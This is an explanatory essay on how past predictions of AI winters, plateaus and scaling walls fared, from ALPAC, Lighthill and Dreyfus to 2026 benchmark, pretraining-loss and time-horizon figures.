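# Predictions of AI winters, plateaus and scaling walls, and how they fared

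## What a prediction of stagnation claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that otherwise take human thought, such as proving theorems, reading handwriting or holding a conversation. The field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and since the 1960s philosophers, government reviewers, investors and many AI researchers have repeatedly predicted that its progress was about to stop. Some expected sponsors to stop funding the work, while others expected the machines to stop improving regardless of funding. A popular recent prediction is narrower, that one method of improving the machines, building them bigger and giving them more data, will stop working.

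### Winters, plateaus and walls

An *AI winter* is a long fall in funding for AI and in interest in it. The term leaves open what AI systems can do. Glover (2023), in *What Is AI Winter?*, includes the usual cause in the definition, which is that AI falls short of its promise or earns no return. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, points out that a bust affects research as well as companies, because it reduces research funding and changes what researchers work on. The phrase dates from a 1984 panel of AI researchers, and the slump that every historian counts as a winter began a few years later.

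A *plateau* is a period in which the capabilities of the best AI systems stop improving, or improve much more slowly than before. A *scaling wall* is a point past which adding more of one input (data, computation, training time) no longer brings worthwhile gains. A wall produces a plateau only if developers have no other way to improve their systems.

In the 1990s, funding for AI fell while research advanced. *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, tracks the slump by attendance at AI conferences, which dropped sharply from a peak in 1986 and hit bottom only around 1999. Startups could not find investors, and grants became harder to get. Meanwhile, language researchers replaced hand-written grammar rules with statistical methods that learned from large bodies of text, and by the end of the decade an ordinary home computer could take dictation.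 In 1996 the manufacturer NCR put a Bell Labs program for reading handwritten digits into its check-reading machines. Little of this work was called AI because the name had become a liability, so some of the apparent decline came from relabeling.

In the 1980s, by contrast, the AI industry boomed while its methods may have stalled. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, quotes a standard textbook's estimate that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Much of that money went into *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. In 1984 two senior researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, argued that these systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. This was an opinion about methods, and nobody at the time kept a general measure of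 what AI could do, so the evidence for a stall is weaker than the evidence for the boom. If Minsky and Schank were right, the stall was in expert systems. Elsewhere, IBM had by 1984 built a speech recognizer that could handle a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence and IBM did not class the work as AI.

### How people build AI systems

Most people who predict stagnation have a particular method in mind, and the methods differ a great deal.

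For the field's first decades the leading approach was *symbolic AI*, in which computers manipulate symbols "according to coded rules of logic," as Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* puts it. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how the makers of expert systems wrote these rules. They interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor who diagnosed blood infections, and turned the answers into candidate rules. Then they ran the program on test cases, traced any errors back through the chain of rules, and asked the specialist what to change. XCON, a celebrated system that configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC, began with 480 rules. Everything such a program can do depends on what a person managed to put into words, and critics focused on this dependence.

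A *neural network* consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Instead of writing rules by hand, the builders show the network examples, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. The best-known early network, the Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s, had a camera of 400 pixels, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Modern networks have many layers of units between input and output, and training them is called *deep learning*. The training relies on backpropagation, which works backward from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits cheap computers with making networks of many layers feasible.

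A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a very large neural network. Its developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they train the model on an enormous collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, is its average error on text it has not seen. The error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. At one half the loss would be about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. "Scaling" usually refers to the regular way this loss falls as developers add data, computation and model size, which researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws.

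A pretrained model is good at continuing a text, but not necessarily at solving problems. Developers therefore add *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model tries tasks, a checker rewards successful attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make success more likely. *Reasoning models* are language models trained, largely in this way, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review.

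Models also use computation to produce each answer, and this *inference compute* has become substantial. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites independent measurements of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. On one set of tests, the model took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, and it wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor.

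Developers can thus spend more on pretraining, on RL or on inference, and a wall in one is little evidence of a wall in the other two. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, all tested on the same body of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line to those figures and found that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, which on its own might have looked like a plateau. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by merging many tests into one score per model, climbed faster after developers began to sell reasoning models in late 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The comparison is loose, because the loss figures come from one company and the index covers the whole field, but it shows that slow gains in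 pretraining do not necessarily mean slow improvement in the best systems.

### Four questions for scoring a prediction

Whether a prediction of stagnation came true depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Which quantity was to stop growing?
2. By what mechanism?
3. By when?
4. What did that quantity then do?

People often confuse a quantity with its rate of growth. In an example from Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity that the world adds for AI each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth has slowed sharply, but the amount added each quarter still doubles about every nine months. A loosely worded forecast from 2023 can confuse the prediction that the build-out would slow, which was right, with the prediction that it would stop, which was wrong.

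The mechanism matters because a forecast can come true for reasons the forecaster didn't give. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, scaled back its AI program in the late 1980s. Several of its projects had disappointed, but Communications of the ACM also lists the Reagan-era budget cuts among the causes. Someone who had predicted the cutback solely from the weakness of the technology would deserve only part of the credit. A correct forecast based on the wrong mechanism is also a poor reason to trust the forecaster's next one.

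Optimists have been as careless about dates as pessimists. In a 1957 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Nobody can say when that forecast expired. His prediction in the same talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years can be scored, and it missed by thirty years, since a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that the breakthroughs he thought necessary would take "five to 500 years", an honest estimate but too wide a range to score.

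Suppose that in January 2027 two columnists, Ruth and Karl, both announce that AI is about to stall. Ruth writes, "Deep learning is running on fumes, and a reckoning is coming." Karl writes, "Because developers are running out of fresh text to train on, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2027 will be at most five points above the best score at the end of 2026."

Two years later, Ruth can claim success if share prices have fallen, a well-known AI company has failed, or a much-advertised model has disappointed its users. If none of this has happened, she can say the reckoning is still coming. No event can prove her wrong, because she named no quantity or date. Her readers will fill these in themselves, probably with hindsight.

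Karl is taking a real risk by predicting that the record will rise by at most five points in a whole year, since a single release in November 2026 raised it by that much. Anyone can check the score on January 1, 2028. He will have been wrong if it has risen by twelve points. If it has risen by only two because a war cut off the supply of chips, he will have been right about the index but wrong about the reason. His five-point margin is also sensible. When Epoch AI changed its method of calculation in 2026, the scores of the stronger models moved by about one point on average, so a similar change could have decided whether a forecast of "at most one point" was correct.

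Many famous claims about AI hitting its limits resemble Ruth's. Some may have been wise warnings, which can do good without being measurable, but nobody can score them as right or wrong.

Even a forecast with a number and a date can be hard to check. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, forecast the highest *time horizon* that METR would measure for any model by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, here one half. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By March, Cotra had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*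 (2026) that the forecast was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks long enough to distinguish between the strongest models, and the 95% confidence interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true value could have been barely above the old record or far above Cotra's 80th percentile.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

On November 9, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from the previous high of 169. Bogaart and colleagues note that the new score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

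On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

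Pretraining progress had also sped up. Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026, after which the loss in OpenAI's figures fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times the earlier rate.

Models did much worse on other tests from the same month. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecast that AI would stall at mathematics before 2026 has failed. Forecasts about judgment and everyday professional work are harder to dismiss, although the models' poor results there don't show that they have stopped improving.

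## Official reviews that ended funding

For most of AI's first three decades, a few government agencies paid for nearly all of the research. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that this left researchers vulnerable, because most of the early work took place in a few well-connected laboratories that needed large, expensive computers and had little to sell to anyone else. To keep their grants, researchers had to persuade sponsors that a spectacular success was close. A sponsor who began to doubt this could commission a review, and if the reviewers found that researchers had promised more than they delivered, a single decision could end funding for a whole line of research.

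Forecasts in these reviews are hard to score, because a forecast that leads a sponsor to end funding can help cause the predicted stall. The two best-known cases are a 1966 American report on machine translation and a 1973 British report on AI as a whole.

### The box in the pen

On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. Few practical examples of machine translation existed before then (Hutchins 2006). The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Codes stored with the words determined which rule applied, such as whether to swap two words or which of two English equivalents to choose. It translated more than sixty sentences, many of them about chemistry, all of which its designers had chosen beforehand. Over the next decade the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work.

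The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s, came to see it as unreasonable to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality. He said so in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), a survey for the US Office of Naval Research, one of the sponsors. A year later, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he based his argument on a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

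Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that, in a sentence about a toy box in a pen, "pen" means a child's playpen rather than a writing instrument. Grammar and dictionaries don't settle the meaning, but anyone who knows English understands it at once because they know the relative sizes of these objects.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had hoped that a computer could determine the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already understand what they are reading. When his colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia" and called the idea "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they can work them out on the spot instead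 of storing them. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus soon raised a related objection to AI as a whole.

Bar-Hillel conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that an entire scientific article might perhaps contain none. But if they occur at all, a person has to check the output, so he wanted developers to plan for a human editor from the start. He also warned against measuring progress by the ambiguity already removed. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four cuts these to 3⁴, or 81, but he expected resolving the remaining ambiguity to take many times the effort already spent.

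### ALPAC counts the cost

By 1964 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been funding machine translation research for about ten years and wanted advice on it. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, with members from linguistics, psychology and computing. At least one member, Oettinger, had already made up his mind on the main question, having agreed in print with the outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger 1963).

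ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is largely a study of costs. The committee compared an Air Force system in Ohio, which turned Russian into rough English for people to correct, with the human translators the government already used.

| Service | Cost per 1,000 words | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine with human editing | $36 | 109 days |
| Outside translators under contract to the Air Force | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
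| Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office using freelance translators | $16 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The comparison is rough. The $16 price is for English words and the other two are for Russian words, and an English translation usually has more words than its Russian original. But the machine's figure leaves out overhead and equipment costs.

The committee also had results from a test in which people who read physics papers in raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After a human editor had corrected the output, readers were still 11% slower and comprehension was 13% lower. Samples in the report show why. A system descended from Georgetown's translated the Russian for "guinea pig", literally "little sea pig", as "the maritime piglets". ALPAC printed eleven of the 1954 sentences beside this output, among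 them "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine", and remarked that the older sample was more readable. After ten years of work, the programs were translating real scientific prose instead of chosen sentences, and their output was worse.

The committee also found no shortage of translators that machines could relieve. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

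ALPAC recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, and pay separately for practical improvements such as faster editing and better glossaries. Pierce estimated that the linguistics would cost $2.5 to $3 million a year, more than the government had been spending on average. The Academy attached his estimate to the report because some feared that officials would read the report alone as a reason to end linguistic research too.

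The fear was reasonable because, according to Hutchins (1996), most funded work on language processing at the time was in practice work on full-scale translation, so a cut to translation was largely a cut to language processing as a whole. Haigh writes that American funding for machine translation dried up after the report. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, counted only a few remaining American projects, including those at Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. The translation company Pangeanic considers the report's impact exaggerated, since some work continued, notably at Wayne State University.

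### Was ALPAC right about translation?

The committee was right about the near term. It saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and none arrived for general text in the following decade. But it was too dismissive of narrow subjects. In a footnote, it granted that programs had translated simple or selected text very well, but declared this of no practical significance. In 1977 the Canadian government began using a program called METEO to translate weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences.

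Bar-Hillel was right about full automation, but his near-term record is more mixed. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he also expected machines and human editors to translate commercially together in the near future. When ALPAC tried this, editing the machine's output took as long as translating from scratch. Simpler aids did better. In a German military test, translators without a computer-made glossary took 66% longer on average than those with one.

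The long-term forecasts should be scored separately. ALPAC made almost no claim about the distant future, but it quoted the MIT researcher Victor Yngve, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. Bar-Hillel (1962) went much further and wrongly predicted that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific text.

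His prediction failed because of statistical methods, which he had examined and rejected in a 1960 survey that criticized the "overestimation of statistics". In the late 1980s, IBM researchers set aside hand-written grammar and used the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament to estimate which French words correspond to which English ones. Google opened a free statistical translator in 2006 and moved it to neural networks in 2016. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation.

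Current language models correctly interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. He was right that this requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. Models learn much of it from pretraining text, an approach closer to Weaver's proposal than to an encyclopedia.

ALPAC's economic reasoning also held up poorly. The committee saw no sense in mechanizing a trade of fewer than 5,000 people. Requests for one free government translation service were five times what it could supply, but the committee dismissed this evidence because it believed demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable. The use of free online translation later showed how large that demand was.

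Translation programs had stopped improving in useful ways before the funding cut, which counts against blaming the committee for the stall. Nobody in Canada, Europe or the Soviet Union produced good general translation in the 1970s either, though ALPAC had no authority over budgets there. The methods that eventually worked needed large digital collections of translated text and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966. American linguistics probably lost some productive years, and systems like METEO might have come sooner, but it is hard to believe that steady funding would have brought today's translation systems forward by decades.

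### The Lighthill report

In 1971 the head of Britain's Science Research Council, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for a survey of AI. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and the University of Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. Haigh says the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Drawing on Lighthill's papers, Agar (2020) confirms in *What is science for?* that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. But Agar also finds that Lighthill had his own motive, a career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

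The council published the survey with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), and the contributors disagree with one another. Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both worthwhile, if disappointing. Category B, "building robots", was meant to connect the two, and included general problem solving, chess programs and conversation in ordinary language. He found little progress in this category and no good reason to continue it. Agar notes the irony that Michie had divided the field in a very similar way for the same council in the mid-1960s.

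Lighthill's main technical argument was the *combinatorial explosion*. If a program has n options at each step and must plan r steps ahead, there are nʳ possible plans. With ten options and six steps there are a million plans, which a computer that checks a million plans a second can check in one second. With twelve steps there are a trillion, which would take the same computer eleven and a half days. A machine a thousand times faster could plan only three steps further in the same time.

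Programmers get around this with *heuristics*, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising options. If a heuristic cuts ten options to three at each step, the twelve-step search falls to 3¹², about 531,000 plans, and takes half a second. Lighthill accepted that this worked, but objected that people supplied the heuristics one narrow subject at a time, so a program's success reflected human intelligence and did not carry over to anything else. He admired a recent program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss and rearrange blocks on an imaginary table, but expected the explosion to prevent it from being extended to a much wider world.

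The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the B in Lighthill's scheme should stand for basic research into the principles behind intelligent behavior, and that nobody could yet know how much heuristics could achieve. Michie, whose laboratory was at stake, objected that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories. He argued that aircraft design and the study of bird flight are linked by aerodynamics, not by the building of wind tunnels.

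John McCarthy debated Lighthill on BBC television in June 1973 and then published *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. His main objection was that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's central activity, the study of problem solving for its own sake. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to deal with it. But he conceded that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that some inventors of general methods had published predictions that proved wrong. Lighthill rated the best chess programs as experienced amateurs. McCarthy had a £250 bet that they would do better by 1978, which he lost.

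### Scoring Lighthill

Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. His central judgment was sound for that period. He thought a general-purpose problem solver "as remote as ever", and nobody built one before 2000. Even the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 fits his account, since it combined fast search with rules, largely supplied by people, for judging positions.

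Lighthill's predictions about category A, the part of AI he preferred, fared worse. He called recognizing handwritten characters "completely out of reach" and large spending on ordinary speech recognition "wholly wasted". By the end of the 1990s, banks' machines were reading handwritten digits and home computers were taking dictation. Both relied on programs that learned from examples. Lighthill had considered such learning for speech and judged it feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

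Learning also weakened Lighthill's general argument in the long run. Blind search is as hard as it ever was, but a trained network can learn which options are worth trying. Sutherland had admitted in 1972 that no one knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, and learning later provided a way. Language models now translate, write software and prove theorems with one general method. Lighthill did not say how long such a method would remain impossible, so he was not wrong about this, but his report is not evidence of a permanent limit.

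The report had its greatest effect in Britain. A later introduction to Lighthill and colleagues' text describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the academic establishment that lasted almost a decade, until a review meeting in 1982 led to a new national program. But British work was already weak. Sutherland, who was defending the field, estimated before the cuts that much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories.

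There is less reason to think that Lighthill's report ended any funding in the United States. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had long given a few American laboratories large sums without competitive review or specific deliverables. In 1973, Haigh writes, Congress prohibited the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs. Legislators were worried about the military's power over universities after Vietnam, a concern unrelated to whether AI worked. Grants came with more conditions, which affected the most famous laboratories, although membership of the main American AI society kept growing. Those laboratories did not build a general problem solver in the 1970s either, which suggests that Lighthill's forecast would have held even without the British cuts.

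Agar cites a 1986 interview in which Lighthill claimed that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He had a fair point about general-purpose programs, but British AI is poor evidence for his claim because his forecast had influenced what British researchers had the money to try.

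## The argument that rules cannot capture human skill

Eight years before the Lighthill report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that AI research would stall however much time and money went into it. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) argued that the research was based on a false picture of human intelligence. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold because they had once extracted mercury from what looked like dirt.

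Dreyfus taught at MIT, and his brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization set up to support the US Air Force. According to Brey (2001), this connection led RAND to hire Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dreyfus later expanded his report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

### Simon's forecasts

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967.

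In 1960 Simon added that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people overstate how extreme this prediction was, since Simon expected humans to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But Simon's reason was cost, and he still expected machines to be technically able to do those jobs. In another forecast from 1960, quoted in Communications of the ACM, he predicted that machines would be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

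Dreyfus saw a recurring pattern behind such forecasts, in which a dramatic early success led to optimism and then to unexpected difficulty. He found it in game playing, problem solving and translation. In 1956, for example, a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, he wrote, the only improvement was that machines played badly on a full board. He thought that pattern recognition had stalled without even an easy early success. Slow progress alone doesn't show that a method has a limit, so he also needed to explain why these programs were stuck.

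### What the programs left out

The programs of the time worked through explicit lists of possibilities. Dreyfus argued that people usually notice what matters first. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud. The player began by noticing that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Newell and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move, which leaves little room for checking every piece and its defenders. Dreyfus concluded that the player noticed the rook by taking in the whole board at the edge of attention, which draws the eye to the place that matters.

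Dreyfus made a similar point about solving problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned proofs in logic by ignoring minor steps at first. But before they began programming, they had themselves sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that required insight, and that it left only routine work for the machine.

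Dreyfus used betting on horses to show why adding more rules fails. He allowed that a program comparing each horse's age, jockey and past results might do better than an average handicapper. But the favorite might be allergic to goldenrod. If the programmer adds a rule about allergies, the program also needs data on whether goldenrod grows near the track, whether it is in flower, and perhaps whether rain has cleared the pollen. If a jockey then fights with a horse's owner, the programmer has to add rules about quarrels too.

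A program that tries to predict a race by checking every fact that might matter won't finish before the race starts. If it checks only a fixed list, it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the result. The programmer could add a rule for choosing which facts to check, but the right choice depends on the circumstances, so that rule needs further rules about when to apply it. A person who hears about a fight before the race sees at once that it might matter.

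### Four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed one main assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps. By 1972 he was attributing four to AI researchers, who in his view treated them as axioms when they were really untested hypotheses:

1. The biological assumption: the brain processes information with something like on/off switches.
2. The psychological assumption: the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, whether or not people are aware of it.
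3. The epistemological assumption: researchers can express all knowledge in formal rules, even if people don't think by following them.
4. The ontological assumption: the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can represent on its own.

AI could work even if the biological and psychological assumptions were false, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. By the early 1970s, few researchers still believed that the brain works through on/off switches. Dreyfus's case therefore depends mostly on his objections to the epistemological and ontological assumptions.

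Dreyfus objected that much of what people know is skill, such as recognizing a face, driving a car or finding the right thing to say. People learn these skills through practice and can't fully state what they have learned. Even explicit facts make sense only against a background of needs, habits and culture, which comes partly from having a body. A computer has no needs or body, so he thought it couldn't tell what was relevant. The 1965 report mentions the body only in passing, but the idea became much more important in his later work.

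### Papert's reply

Muehlhauser finds that AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented his arguments when they did. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and colleague of Dreyfus at MIT, did respond at length, and angrily, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He soon went on to co-write a well-known critique of early neural networks.

In response to the racing example, Papert argued that people also overlook decisive facts, and that Dreyfus was comparing real machines with an infallible human. He added that proving computers have some limit would not help researchers unless the proof showed where the limit was.

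Dreyfus had also argued that language traps a computer in a circle, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Papert said that Dreyfus kept mistaking his own failure to think of a method for proof that none existed.

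Some of Dreyfus's technical claims were wrong. He said checkers programs succeeded because a computer could explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead. With only five options per move, that would mean 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences, and a computer checking a million a second would need three years. The error mattered because Dreyfus used the claim to explain why computers could master checkers but not chess.

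Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. But Papert had no solution to the problem of relevance either. He thought an intelligent machine would need a great deal of knowledge, and that the main obstacles were a lack of money and skilled programmers.

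### Dreyfus loses at chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. An AI newsletter reprinted the game with his sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

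Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but his report did contain a prediction. He listed chess among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and wrote that significant developments in these areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Papert saw a dilemma. If Mac Hack was a significant development, Dreyfus had a poor method for locating the limits of computers. If it was not, the limit might lie beyond ordinary human ability, and researchers aiming only for ordinary ability were not deluding themselves.

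In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The digital computer could examine about 200 million positions a second and judged them mostly by rules that people had supplied. Its victory clearly contradicted Dreyfus's expectation that such programs would run into a fundamental limit. It did not refute everything he said about search, because he had allowed that only experiments could show how far faster machines would get. Chess is also a poor test of his argument about horse races, because every relevant fact is on the board or in the record of the game.

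### Cyc

A better test began in the early 1980s. By then, many AI researchers had moved from looking for powerful reasoning methods to collecting background knowledge. Papert had mentioned ideas that might take a hundred person-years to program. Doug Lenat planned a project twenty times as large, called Cyc after "encyclopedia".

Lenat's plan had two stages, according to Communications of the ACM. People would first spend about 2,000 person-years writing down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could reason with. Cyc would then know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industrial consortium formed to meet Japanese competition, paid for the work. The magazine credits Lenat with 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but figures that large may describe the whole consortium.

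Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, and a private company still develops and licenses it. But it never became the self-educating system that Lenat had planned, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. Dreyfus's argument may explain why, since even a sensible rule such as "People who fall out of airplanes die" fails if the person is wearing a parachute, the airplane is parked, or the story is a cartoon.

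Cyc received decades of work and far more labor than Papert had in mind, so it is strong evidence against the idea that hand-written knowledge only needed a bigger team, though it doesn't prove that 300 million rules would also have failed. Language models have since done something close to Lenat's second stage, learning from huge amounts of text, without the hand-coded first stage.

### How his claims fared

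Dreyfus was largely right that progress with hand-written rules would stall. Such rules worked for chess and some narrow commercial tasks, but not for everyday language or common sense. Even Terry Winograd, whose blocks program had impressed Lighthill, later said that its famous dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably. Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus's report, but after reading it, he thought its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

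Dreyfus's predictions about timing fared worse. He wrote that the boundary "may be near" and twenty pages later that it "is near", without saying how near or to what. Machine translation had stalled, as ALPAC confirmed the following year, but a much better chess program appeared within two years. Dreyfus had also counted print-reading machines among the disappointments, but Papert wrote that by 1968 buyers could choose from several dozen kinds. Rule-based AI had its greatest commercial success in the 1980s, long after Dreyfus had warned that it was close to its limit.

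Dreyfus was wrong that digital computers could not do these tasks at all, since they now translate, recognize faces and hold conversations. Muehlhauser charitably suggests that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with symbolic methods. This fits some passages, but elsewhere Dreyfus plainly meant the hardware, since he advised people to cooperate with digital computers for now and hope for non-digital machines in the long run.

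Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could simulate the brain in principle, but thought it hopeless in practice because nobody knew the equations that describe the brain, and solving them would take far too long. He missed that a program could learn a skill from examples, without explicit rules for the task or an accurate simulation of the brain. He even quoted a good description of such a system. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon had imagined a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual parts had no simple, easily described function. Shannon thought this might take a new type of computer, but neural networks do it on digital chips.

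### Dreyfus and neural networks

When interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, Dreyfus welcomed them as an alternative to symbolic AI, but he did not expect them to succeed easily. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart argued that a network can generalize from its examples in many ways, and that people would find most of these bizarre. They thought a network might require human needs and emotions and a humanlike body to generalize as people do. By 2007 Dreyfus considered the argument with symbolic AI settled: "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up."

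Learned systems resemble Dreyfus's account of skill in some ways. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as the leading conventional program and still beat it, because its network had learned which moves were worth examining. Wollowski (2024), in the computer science lecture *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks had overtaken people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, with problem solving as the exception. Williams has since reported that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which, if correct, would make problem solving a much weaker exception.

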